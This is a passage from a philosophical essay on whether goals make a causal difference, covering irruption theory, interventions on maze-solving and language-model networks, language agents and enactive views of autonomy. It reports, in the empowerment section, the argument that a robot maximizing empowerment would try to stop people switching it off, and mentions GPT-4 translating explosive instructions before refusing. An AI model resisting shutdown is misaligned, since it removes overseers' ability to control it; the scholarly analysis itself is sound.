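Later work is also divided. *Interpretability of inter-brain synchronization/desynchronization based on the irruption theory* (Kurihara, Osu and Froese, 2025) uses the theory to reinterpret conflicting findings about familiarity and synchrony, and suggests that switching between synchrony and desynchrony may be the neural basis of social interaction. Osu told the 2025 conference that synchrony can be greater in pairs who are less close or perform worse, and proposed that this reflects a greater effort to engage. *The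 relationship between stability of interpersonal coordination and inter-brain EEG synchronization* likewise found signs that synchrony goes with less stable coordination when people tap in alternation. But if people who try harder to engage have more synchronized brains, that counts against the simple form of the prediction. So does *Positive interactions and active mentalizing facilitate inter-brain synchronization in couples*, a 2026 study that found more synchrony in positive interactions than in negative ones, and more when partners thought about each other's minds than when they counted.

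Froese, Loh and Putri allow for such results by saying that engagement also produces synchrony, and that this may outweigh or cancel the effect of involvement. That is possible, but it again means that involvement could come with either more or less synchrony. The measure is also unreliable. *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies* shows that the estimates depend on researchers' choices during analysis, and *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* points out that two brains may synchronize just because they are processing similar things.

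### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would separate caring about an outcome from working hard to decide. Donation choices allow this. Someone who cares deeply about one charity and dislikes another has an easy choice that matters to her. Someone choosing between two charities she knows little about, on the basis of a long and confusing table of figures, has a hard choice that may hardly matter to her. The explanations predict different results:

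| Explanation of neural entropy | Easy choice, cares a lot | Hard choice, cares little |
|---|---|---|
| Irruption theory | Higher | Lower |
| Effort | Lower | Higher |
| Exploration | Lower, since she already knows what she wants | Higher |
| Arousal, after matching trials for pupil size and heart rate | About the same | About the same |

Researchers would need to use the same movements and similar displays in both conditions, and choose the entropy measure, brain region and time window in advance. Higher entropy in the first column would favour Froese's hypothesis over all three rivals. But it would not show that physical causes leave Sid's actions undetermined, since caring might itself be a neural state that makes other neurons more variable. To support that stronger claim, the difference would have to persist as researchers added more physiological measurements to their predictions.

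No published study seems to have this design. Froese's recent commentary, *Quantifying What Is Efficacious Yet Not Observable*, defends the participation criterion and the use of entropy to meet it, but it is not an experiment. His group has also set out to record EEG from pairs of people cooperating in a game. According to the participant sheet, OIST's *Experiment Information* (2024), the aim is to find out how brain rhythms synchronize during cooperation. This would not by itself separate motivation from effort. Rybar's comparison comes closest to the design, and researchers could extend it by asking people how much they care about each organization and how hard they found each choice.

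## Goals as difference-makers in artificial agents

Researchers can read and overwrite every number in an artificial neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. They can therefore replace one of its states, leave the rest of the network as it was, and test directly whether a state that looks like a goal makes a difference to behaviour. Neuroscientists cannot do this with Sid's brain. The exclusion argument applies to artificial networks too, and some of its premises are easier to defend for them than for people.

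### Circuit states as realizers

Suppose a robot walks up Sid's hill to photograph the view. A pattern of voltages in its memory, C1, realizes its having the summit as a target. By closure, some physical state of the robot is enough to turn its motors. Having the summit as a target is not the same property as having C1, because after a restart the robot might store the same target in different memory cells. If the turning of the motors cannot have two distinct sufficient causes, the voltages cause it and the target has no causal role.

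Few people think microchips contain undiscovered forces, so the causal closure of physics is hard to deny for artificial agents. Multiple realization is also routine, since engineers run the same program on different chips. But the exclusion argument gives no reason to think that goals are less causally effective in machines than in people, because the same steps would imply that Sid's intention has no effect either.

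The replies to the exclusion problem also apply to the robot. Kim could identify the robot's target on each occasion with the voltages that store it. A difference-making theorist can say that the robot would still have climbed if it had stored the summit in other cells, but would have gone elsewhere if its target had been the village. By List and Menzies's conditions, the target makes a difference to the robot's climbing and the physical state C1 does not.

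This second reply works only if the agent has an internal state that could have been different. A clockwork toy might also reach the summit if its gears happened to produce the right steps, but nothing inside it could be set to "village" while its other abilities stayed the same. The robot, by contrast, has a fairly stable state that steers it past whatever obstacles it meets towards one outcome, and would steer it towards another if set differently.

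*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a way to look for such states in neural networks. In one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they have all its numbers and operations. The paper discusses methods for establishing when a causal model with a few high-level variables accurately simplifies the detailed one. "Target" could be one of those variables if changing it in the simple model and changing its realizer in the network have matching effects.

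### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system. Taking this stance means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The robot passes if we can predict its detours by assuming that it is trying to reach the top. But passing does not show that the target causes the robot's movements, because something can be an excellent basis for prediction without being a cause, as Kim's gunshot example showed.

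List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats successful prediction and explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A driving licence similarly indicates that someone can drive, but the ability does not consist in having the licence. List proposes three conditions for free will:

- Intentional agency: the system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
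- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

Causal control bears most directly on efficacy. List explains causal control with the same two conditionals he and Menzies used for human intentions. He asks whether a machine's actions are sometimes best explained by its goals rather than by the fine details of its algorithm.

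The condition about alternative possibilities seems to exclude any machine that runs a deterministic program. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the robot reaches a fork before it has selected a destination, and its exact state is either s1 or s2:

| Exact state | High-level description | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | At the fork, no destination selected | It selects the summit |
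| s2 | At the fork, no destination selected | It selects the village |

Each exact state has only one successor, but the high-level description fits both states, so either destination is possible at that level. List thinks this is the relevant level for choice. Both destinations have to be possible before the robot selects one. If both remained possible afterwards, the selection would not control where the robot went.

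A deterministic program can have open possibilities at a higher level, but so can a roulette wheel, if we describe it without the exact speed of the ball. List therefore also requires that treating the system as a choice-making agent explain it clearly better than the alternatives do. He excludes thermostats and simple chess programs because we can explain them well without mentioning choices, but he allows that a machine might qualify if it were too complex for any other explanation to be practical.

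Whether a machine qualifies then seems to depend partly on how much complexity its observers can handle, but causal control does not depend on this. Turning a thermostat up by five degrees makes the heating come on sooner. The setting therefore passes the difference-making test, and the harder question is whether it counts as a goal.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List conflates functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. It warns that companies could avoid blame by pointing to the agency of their systems. It argues that robust free will requires the capacity to revise one's ultimate ends in the light of one's values, and that this capacity presupposes consciousness and attitudes like resentment. It concludes that no current system has this capacity.

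The disagreement is partly about the term "free will", since List also holds that moral responsibility requires more than his three conditions. The objection also does not bear on whether goals causally control behavior, since a robot that could never question its mission might still go up the hill because of that mission.

### Two tests of behaviour

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent more exactly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information.

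In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it was heading with a probability of 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. An experimenter then reduces this to 0.1:

```
Cheese usually on the right:
   heading right:  0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
   heading left:   0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

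Cheese usually on the left:
   heading right:  0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
   heading left:   0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
```

If the mouse learns about the change and starts heading left, the prospect of cheese explains why it used to head right. A mouse that kept going right would have been doing so for some other reason, or just out of habit. A rock that happens to block a pipe also fails the test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

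By this criterion, many artificial systems are not agents on their own. If an engineer converts a heater into a cooler, the thermostat goes on operating it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network by trial and error to obtain more reward. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally would not adapt.

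Training explains why a system has its present structure, just as ancestry does for a bacterium, but something in that structure could still work as a goal now. A network with fixed weights could contain a state that directs it to a target through thousands of unfamiliar mazes, even if it could not cope when its controls were suddenly reversed.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask which outcomes explain an agent's decision. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. With made-up values of 100 for the payment and −30 for the loss of the garage, the test works like this:

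```
Bob lights the fire:                                100 − 30 = 70
He does not, but receives the payment anyway:            100    payment intended
He does not, but the car is destroyed anyway:              0    car's destruction not intended
```

This definition also handles some of the cases that were problems for the difference-making account. If Sid wants both the view and the exercise, and either would be enough to get him up the hill, guaranteeing him only the view at home would not keep him there, but guaranteeing both would. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes with this effect, so they count both as intended.

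Nobody knows what values, if any, a trained network assigns to outcomes. Ward and colleagues therefore suggest guaranteeing an outcome and observing whether the network's behaviour changes. They apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained an agent with the coin always at the far end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour.

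They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4, which they instructed to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended to elicit the word "banana" and not "apple".

The behavioural test is guaranteed to agree with the original definition only if the system always chooses the best available action, however the experimenter alters its situation, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. No one has shown that GPT-4 meets these conditions. The test also doesn't show what inside the system is responsible for its behaviour. Finding that out requires changing the system's internal workings.

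### Moving the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made such changes to a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to find cheese in simulated mazes. The network receives a picture of the maze and at each step moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is.

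During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. In new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model that used only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach it. The choice depended partly on how close the cheese was.

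They then looked about halfway through the network, where it represents the maze in 128 channels. Each channel is a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, which makes 32,768 numbers, or activations, in all. In 11 of the channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze and checked whether its most likely move at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, the results were:

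| Source of the new activations | Cases in which the most likely move changed |
|---|---|
| A maze with the cheese in the same place | 11% |
| A maze with the cheese in a different place | 40% |

This comes close to a direct test of List and Menzies's two conditions. The interventions in the first row changed the exact activations but kept the position they represent, and the network's preferred move stayed the same in 89 per cent of cases. Those in the second row changed the position too, and the move changed almost four times as often. The move should change in well under 100 per cent of these cases, because the new position often lies in the same direction from the fork as the old one. The 11 per cent of first-row cases in which the move changed are a real imperfection, and suggest that the channels also carry some information about other features of the maze.

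Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5. It often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the network's average probability of taking the correct next step on the direct path. They used a geometric mean, which lets them compare paths of different lengths. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures sound higher than they are, because the chances multiply along a path:

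```
Ten steps at 0.647 each:   0.647^10 = 0.013
Ten steps at 0.695 each:   0.695^10 = 0.026
```

Targets far from the usual route to the top right corner were the hardest to reach. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well.

It is also unclear whether the edits changed something like a desire or something like a belief. If a friend convinces Sid that the best view is from the next hill, he will go there, but he still wants the same thing. The edited network likewise seems to treat the new square as the place where the cheese is. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, and the network became much less likely to go towards the cheese. They found that this was often equivalent to preventing the network from perceiving the cheese,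 which seems more like changing a belief than a desire. Adding the same difference did not make the network seek cheese more strongly.

The change of goal would be clearer if the network avoided cheese that it still detected, as in the test suggested for the animats. Mini and colleagues found an internal record of a target's position that affects where the network goes because of the position it represents. This already goes beyond what the intentional stance can establish, though the tendency to approach the recorded position may be spread through the rest of the network.

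### Editing plans in language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its goals, if it has any, are harder to identify than a target square in a maze, so several groups have studied rhyme. To finish a couplet well, a model may need to aim for a rhyming word before it writes the words leading up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of finding. Researchers may decode the coming rhyme much better from the model's state at a certain point than from its state elsewhere, or they may find that replacing that state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme switches the output to the new rhyme. Only the second finding shows that the model uses the information. The distinction matters for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which reports decoding a rough map,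 including the approximate position of the goal, from a model navigating a grid. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the map, but this would also be true if the map were a by-product with no effect on them.

The best-known evidence that a model uses a plan comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they suppressed the internal features for the word the model was going to rhyme with and injected another word. This intervention changed the ending only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.

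Attempts to repeat this with openly available models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are about the same size. *Planning or Improvisation?* steered models while they composed the whole line. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, in 1,540 of them as the first word, but the rhyme never changed. The steering affected the next word without giving the model a goal to work towards.

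A real plan should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by comparing the lines models wrote with and without steering. Steering the rhyme changed the earlier words more than random variation in the output did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

The most reliable edit so far changes which step a model does next in a task with several steps. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identifies a set of attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the text) that seem to fetch the next sub-goal from the task description. The researchers paired prompts in which the model had completed the same steps but had a different step to do next. They then gave these heads the stored information from the other prompt, while the remaining heads used the original. With a set of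 250 heads, the model carried out the other prompt's next step about 94 per cent of the time. The transfer also worked between prompts in different programming languages, which suggests that the heads carried something more general than a particular string of code.

By contrast, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a state that the researchers could read easily but could not use to control behaviour. They could predict fairly well how firmly a model was committed to an action from its state during reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on new cases. Skipping one component of the network changed the action in up to 29.2 per cent of cases, but not in any intended direction. Even a written instruction to disregard misleading reasoning moved the model to the intended action only 1 per cent of the time. According to the paper, the state may still be a cause, because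 the edits covered only some layers and directions in the network.

Even a successful edit may only push the model towards a particular output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers trained models to keep a written record of a changing state, then altered the internal representation of one entry but left the visible text alone. Suppose the text says 3 and they change the internal value to 5:

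| Next operation | If the model computes from the edited value | If the edit merely favours the answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Double | 10 | 7 |

The models' answers followed the edited value and changed appropriately with the next operation. The paper stresses that other kinds of steering may not work this way. A goal needs to pass a similar test, since wanting the view leads Sid along the main path when the gate is open and along another path when it is locked. An edit that gives a model a new goal should produce different actions in different circumstances that all serve that goal.

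### A goal in a memory file

Some artificial agents store their goals in plain English. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

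On one common theory, an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. On another, an agent desires an outcome if its behavior makes most sense as the pursuit of that outcome. The party planner seems to satisfy both, because its conversations would have little in common without the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories they consider. An exception is the theory that desiring an outcome means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, which would exclude any agent that cannot feel.

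To test whether such a goal makes a difference, someone could rewrite the sentence in the file to mention a funeral and leave the language model unchanged. If the agent then arranged a funeral, and if rewording the original sentence without changing its meaning still produced a party, the goal would meet both of List and Menzies's conditions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more cautious about the language models themselves. They point out that beliefs, desires and actions form a triad in which knowing two helps us infer the third. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know it wants food, safety or a mate. We are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

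In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 told a user who reported a heart attack to call for help, and recommended aspirin only when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. The model may have wanted the user to get medical attention. But it would have answered the same way if it had wanted to give the advice that people rate most highly, and believed that they prefer to be told to call for help before being told to take aspirin.

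In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to prioritize avoiding harm over being helpful. The behaviour fits either a change in belief or a change in priorities.

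Such cases are especially hard to resolve when the agent is a language model. Smith and colleagues observe that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and that it may respond to any description of a situation by playing a role. In conversation, the model also takes no actions that could be compared with what it says. Studying agents that use tools and carry out tasks would help, although their behavior has more possible explanations.

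Editing internal states can narrow the possibilities further, but only if there is a relevant state to edit. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece uncovers an attack by another. An opponent could predict and exploit this tendency. Yet the program might have no internal state that represents discovered attacks or a goal of playing them, because each one could emerge separately from its search through possible moves.

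"The goal of an AI system" can therefore refer to several things, and a different change reveals whether each of them matters:

| Where the goal is | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| In the system | The record of the cheese's position | The internal state, with the same maze as input |
| In the prompt | The instruction to make the user say "banana" | The instruction |
| In the training signal | The reward of 10 for reaching the cheese | The reward, followed by retraining |
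| In an observer's description | The chess program's fondness for discovered attacks | No separate state to change |

Confusing what training rewards with what the trained network pursues leads to mistakes. The maze network's training rewarded only reaching the cheese, but the finished network also headed for the corner. Changing the reward after training would have had no effect on the network. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about the suggestion that language models want to reduce their training loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals do not usually think about leaving descendants.

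The line between the prompt and the system is less sharp. The party-planning agent stores its goal in its own memory but passes it to the language model as part of a prompt. The attention heads described in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* also repeatedly attend to the task text, so the prompt serves as a kind of memory while the model works. Where the goal is stored affects whose goal we say it is, but not whether it makes a difference. Sid's plan would work just as well if he had written "summit" on his hand and looked at it at every fork.

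## The enactive case against goals in present machines

Enactive theorists would not accept the comparison between Sid's hand and an agent's memory file. If Sid washes the word "summit" off his hand and forgets it, he misses something he cares about. If someone deletes the sentence about the party, the party-planning agent does something else, and nothing has gone wrong for it. On an enactive view, the goal belongs to whoever wrote the file. The argument has three premises:

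1. A system has a goal of its own only if something is at stake for that system.
2. Something is at stake for a system only if it has to keep itself going by its own activity.
3. Present AI systems do not keep themselves going in that sense.

It follows that no present AI system has a goal of its own, but the sentence in the file may still affect what the agent does. Ruling that out would require the further premise that a goal can have effects as a goal only in a system with something at stake.

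### Autonomy, adaptivity and borrowed values

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask how to build a system for which things matter from its own perspective, not only its designer's. They think a body with sensors and motors is necessary but not sufficient, though many roboticists had hoped it would be enough, and they add two requirements. The first, constitutive autonomy, means that the system generates its own identity, as a cell does by making the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The second, adaptivity, means that the system regulates its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of its survival, as organisms do.

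A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its charge falls to 15 per cent seems adaptive, but an engineer chose that limit. If the battery runs flat, the robot is undamaged and only needs charging. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, point out that a limit set from outside could satisfy the requirement of adaptivity but would conflict with constitutive autonomy.

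Froese and Ziemke make the same complaint about values. A standard list of design principles for robots included giving the robot information about whether its actions were good or bad. Guckelsberger and Salge explain that this lets the designer decide what counts as good. For example, the experimenters trained the maze network with a reward for reaching the cheese because that was what they wanted it to do, although the network does not eat.

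Unlike a bacterium, which makes its own membrane, an artificial agent may not even set its own boundaries. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, observes that researchers who evolve robots decide what counts as one individual before selection begins. A language agent could be the model, one running copy of it, or that copy together with its files, and nothing the system does seems to settle which.

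The third premise is hard to dispute for most current systems. A language model is a long list of numbers that can sit in storage for a year and then work exactly as before, and technicians replace the disks that fail. An agent that had to earn the rent for its own servers would come closer to the enactive requirement, since it would stop running if it could not pay, but it still would not make or repair any of its parts.

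### Keeping options open

Guckelsberger and Salge suggest a value function that does not mention cheese or any other task. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent could influence what it will later perceive. Let A be its action and S′ what its sensors register next. I(A; S′) is the information, in bits, that the action carries about the sensor reading, and p(a) is how often the agent chooses each action:

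```
empowerment = the highest I(A; S′) that any choice of p(a) can achieve
```

Without noise, this is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent could bring about and notice. The figures below are for a robot that can stay put or move one step in any of four directions, and for the mouse on ice, which ends up where it was heading three times out of four:

```
Robot on open ground:       5 possible results    log2(5) = 2.32 bits
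Robot in a corner:          3 possible results    log2(3) = 1.58 bits
Robot switched off:         1 possible result     log2(1) = 0 bits
Mouse heading left or right on ice:               1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits
```

A robot that maximizes empowerment, its potential influence on what it perceives, stays out of corners and keeps its options open even without an assigned task. Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the limit of the robot's viability. Switching the robot off reduces its empowerment to zero, even if its battery is full. They infer that a robot built to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. They also argue that by keeping its empowerment above zero, the robot preserves its ability to continue doing so, and that this circularity amounts to the self-maintenance that constitutive autonomy requires.

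They concede, however, that maximizing empowerment does not make an agent precarious, and that switching off an ordinary robot usually does it no harm. This seems to undermine their claim about self-maintenance. A robot on open ground could keep its 2.32 bits of empowerment for years without making or repairing anything. Conversely, a patient under a general anaesthetic cannot act or perceive, but her body keeps maintaining itself and she wakes up. Influence over one's surroundings and self-maintenance usually occur together in animals, but they are different. And a programmer still has to decide that the robot will maximize empowerment, just as the experimenters decided that the network should find cheese.

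### Robots with habits

Another proposal, from Di Paolo (2003), is to build robots that acquire habits instead of robots with a metabolism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese develop this idea as "sensorimotor autonomy" in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). If a robot's internal connections grew stronger with use and faded without it, a weekly trip up the hill could sustain itself as Sid's Saturday walks do. A locked gate would then be bad for the habit, whether or not the robot's designers considered it bad.

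Smoking, one of their own examples, raises a difficulty because it is a self-sustaining habit that harms the smoker. What is good for a habit, then, need not be good for whoever has it. If the robot's route fades from its memory, the habit has ended, but the robot may be no worse off. An enactive theorist could answer that an agent with many interlocking habits consists partly of them, so losing one would mean losing part of itself. That is plausible for Sid, whose friends and view of himself are bound up with his walks, but much less so for a robot with one route.

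Kiverstein and colleagues ask whether the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, could describe such agents mathematically. According to the principle, organisms persist by staying in the states that are probable for creatures of their kind, as fish stay in water. A sensory state is "surprising" to the extent that it is improbable. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never lower:

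```
free energy = surprise + error in the organism's estimate of what caused its sensations
```

The error cannot be negative, so low free energy guarantees low surprise. Organisms can reduce free energy by changing their estimates or by acting, which is called active inference.

The free energy principle applies to too many systems to pick out agents. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam come to swing in step, and we can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In *adaptive* active inference, a system chooses between sequences of actions by how much free energy it expects each to produce. It favours actions that lead to preferred sensations (instrumental value) and reduce uncertainty (epistemic value).

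Their main example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues, which can run straight ahead or tumble. With made-up values, its choices might go like this:

| Stage | Action | Instrumental value | Epistemic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it knows what tumbling does | Run | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | Tumble | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.6** |
| After it has learned | Run | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.4** |
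| | Tumble | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The bacterium tumbles at first, because it can learn something from tumbling, and then goes back to running. Kiverstein and colleagues regard this as a minimal form of sensorimotor agency, because it uses changes in free energy as feedback on how well it is doing.

Two groups of critics doubt that the mathematics suits living things. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that a system that keeps returning to the same set of states loses the effects of its past, whereas an organism's past changes it permanently. Aguilera and colleagues argue that the equations hold only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent modulates the relationship from its own side. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealizations, and that a real system can violate them for a time but still conform to them on average. They acknowledge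 that nobody has yet built the models that would settle the question.

They also concede that the simulated bacterium may be only a *model* of autonomy, since it has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings. It prefers rising sugar because its model makes rising sugar probable in advance, and it would not starve without sugar. They grant a second objection, from Froese and the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi, that meaning can make no difference to what happens in a fully deterministic simulation. Neither point settles whether the preference for sugar affects what the simulated bacterium does. Reversing the preference and running the program again would test that.

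### Metabolism and the mapmaker

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, restate the case with reference to current AI. Their subject is consciousness, but they rely on much the same premises about what is at stake for a system. They call a machine a "tin-can" robot if engineers built and connected its controller, sensors and motors, so that none of its parts produces or maintains the others. However sophisticated its behaviour, such a robot has no interest in its own survival, whereas a hungry animal does, because its hunger is a condition of the same body that needs the food.

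Adding living tissue to a machine does not by itself give it goals. Nasuto and colleagues used a culture of rat neurons to control a mobile robot. The cells received signals from the robot's sensors and sent signals to its motors, but the system showed no sign of independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that this was because it lacked the metabolic organization of a whole animal. The experiment cannot establish this, because the small culture also lacked nearly all the circuitry of a rat's brain.

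They also argue that what a machine computes depends on who is interpreting it. An electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, computes AND if 5 volts stands for "true", but OR if 0 volts does. Similarly, someone could read the voltages in the hill-climbing robot's memory as "summit" or as a position in chess.

But how anyone reads the voltages makes no difference to where the robot goes. If they are replaced with the voltages that send it to the village, it will go there whatever anyone calls them. Ryota Kanai, whom Bishop and Nasuto quote, makes the same point: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Bishop and Nasuto accept that a machine's causal organization does not depend on an observer. They answer that Kanai still has to specify which *type* of organization matters, and that types are abstract, but this applies equally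 to "intending to climb", which is also a type with many realizers. They also answer that causal organization alone does not determine whether anything is at stake, but this repeats the second premise.

Another of Bishop and Nasuto's replies resembles Kim's argument. Ron Chrisley suggests that computation could be necessary for making a system conscious without being sufficient, as a fast car is for winning a race. Bishop and Nasuto respond that only the physical processes have effects, not the computational description. By that reasoning, Sid's intention has no effects either, unless it is identical with a physical process. Bishop and Nasuto accept that each instance of consciousness is identical with a physical process, so they would need a reason to deny that the robot's target is identical with its voltages.

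Bishop and Nasuto's boldest claim is that the relevant kind of self-production is all or nothing. Robert Rosen, a mathematical biologist, held that living things have a property called closure, meaning that the activity of the whole produces every component that does any producing. His student Aloisius Louie formalized this idea, and Bishop and Nasuto take the result to show that adding parts to a machine can never gradually bring it to life. Even if the proof is sound, it concerns a class of mathematical structures. It can show that a partly closed network is not closed, but not that a system with such a network has nothing at stake, or that goals require closure. Potter and Mitchell, who also start from organisms, treat their conditions for agency as matters of degree.

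### Irruptions in a digital computer

Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, doubt that deep neural networks or robots with bodies solve the problem of meaning. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Froese and Taguchi accept that a program could act *as if* it had norms of its own. They argue that meaning can make a real difference only if the agent's interactions with its environment are partly indeterminate. In 2023 Froese and Georgii Karelin presented the hard problem of efficacy to artificial life researchers, who build such simulations.

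The axioms of irruption theory imply that motivations can't affect an ordinary computer program whose every step follows from the last, because on this theory motivations have effects only where physical causes leave behaviour open. Digital hardware is also designed to prevent the amplification that Froese's scalability thesis requires. A circuit treats one range of voltages as 1 and a lower range as 0, and restores each signal to its proper level when passing it on, so small disturbances die out. Closer to Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory* describes irruptions as "deviations from the statistically expected physiological path". Engineers would call a comparable deviation in a computer a fault and try to correct it.

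Language models may look like an exception, because they usually pick each token at random. Suppose a model gives "up" a probability of 0.6 and "down" 0.4. The program typically makes the choice with a pseudo-random generator, which calculates each number from the one before. In this toy version, "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16, and the program picks "up" if the result is below 0.6:

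```
Rule:                next number = (5 × last number + 3) mod 16
Starting from 7:     6       1       8       11      10
Divided by 16:       0.38    0.06    0.50    0.69    0.63
Token:               up      up      up      down    down
```

Starting from 7 always gives the same five tokens. An observer who knows only the probabilities has 0.97 bits of uncertainty at each step, but also knowing the rule and the starting number removes that uncertainty. Froese's theory concerns unpredictability that remains given the complete physical past, and none remains here. Programmers can also raise the entropy of a model's output by making the probabilities more even, but this doesn't make the model any more motivated.

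If the generator were replaced with a device that measures quantum noise, physics would leave each token open, but the theory requires more than that. If a new goal changes the probability of "up" from 0.6 to 0.9, it does so through the program's ordinary calculations, and the noise behaves as before. For an irruption, the goal would have to influence the noise in a way those calculations did not already explain.

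So the argument from irruptions and the argument from self-maintenance exclude different systems:

| System | Does it maintain itself? | Do physical causes leave its behaviour open? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a pseudo-random generator | No | No |
| The same model with a quantum noise source | No | Yes |
| Imaginary artificial cell that follows deterministic laws | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, if physics is indeterministic at the relevant scale |

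Neither argument implies any limit on what machines can do. The irruption argument is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that a goal needs a gap in physical causation. List would say that a deterministic robot has open alternatives at the level where we describe its choices, and his difference-making test does not require a gap at any level.

### Effects without stakes

Nobody chooses their first goals. Evolution made Sid want food, and his parents may have taught him to like hills. If goals that came from elsewhere had no effects, most of Sid's would have none. A goal's origin cannot determine whether it has effects, since a robot assembled by lightning with the same voltages in its memory as a designed robot would take the same path. Froese and Ziemke's complaint about outside values is more convincing if it concerns what a goal does for the system now. Satisfying his hunger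 keeps Sid alive, whereas reaching the cheese does nothing to keep the maze network in existence.

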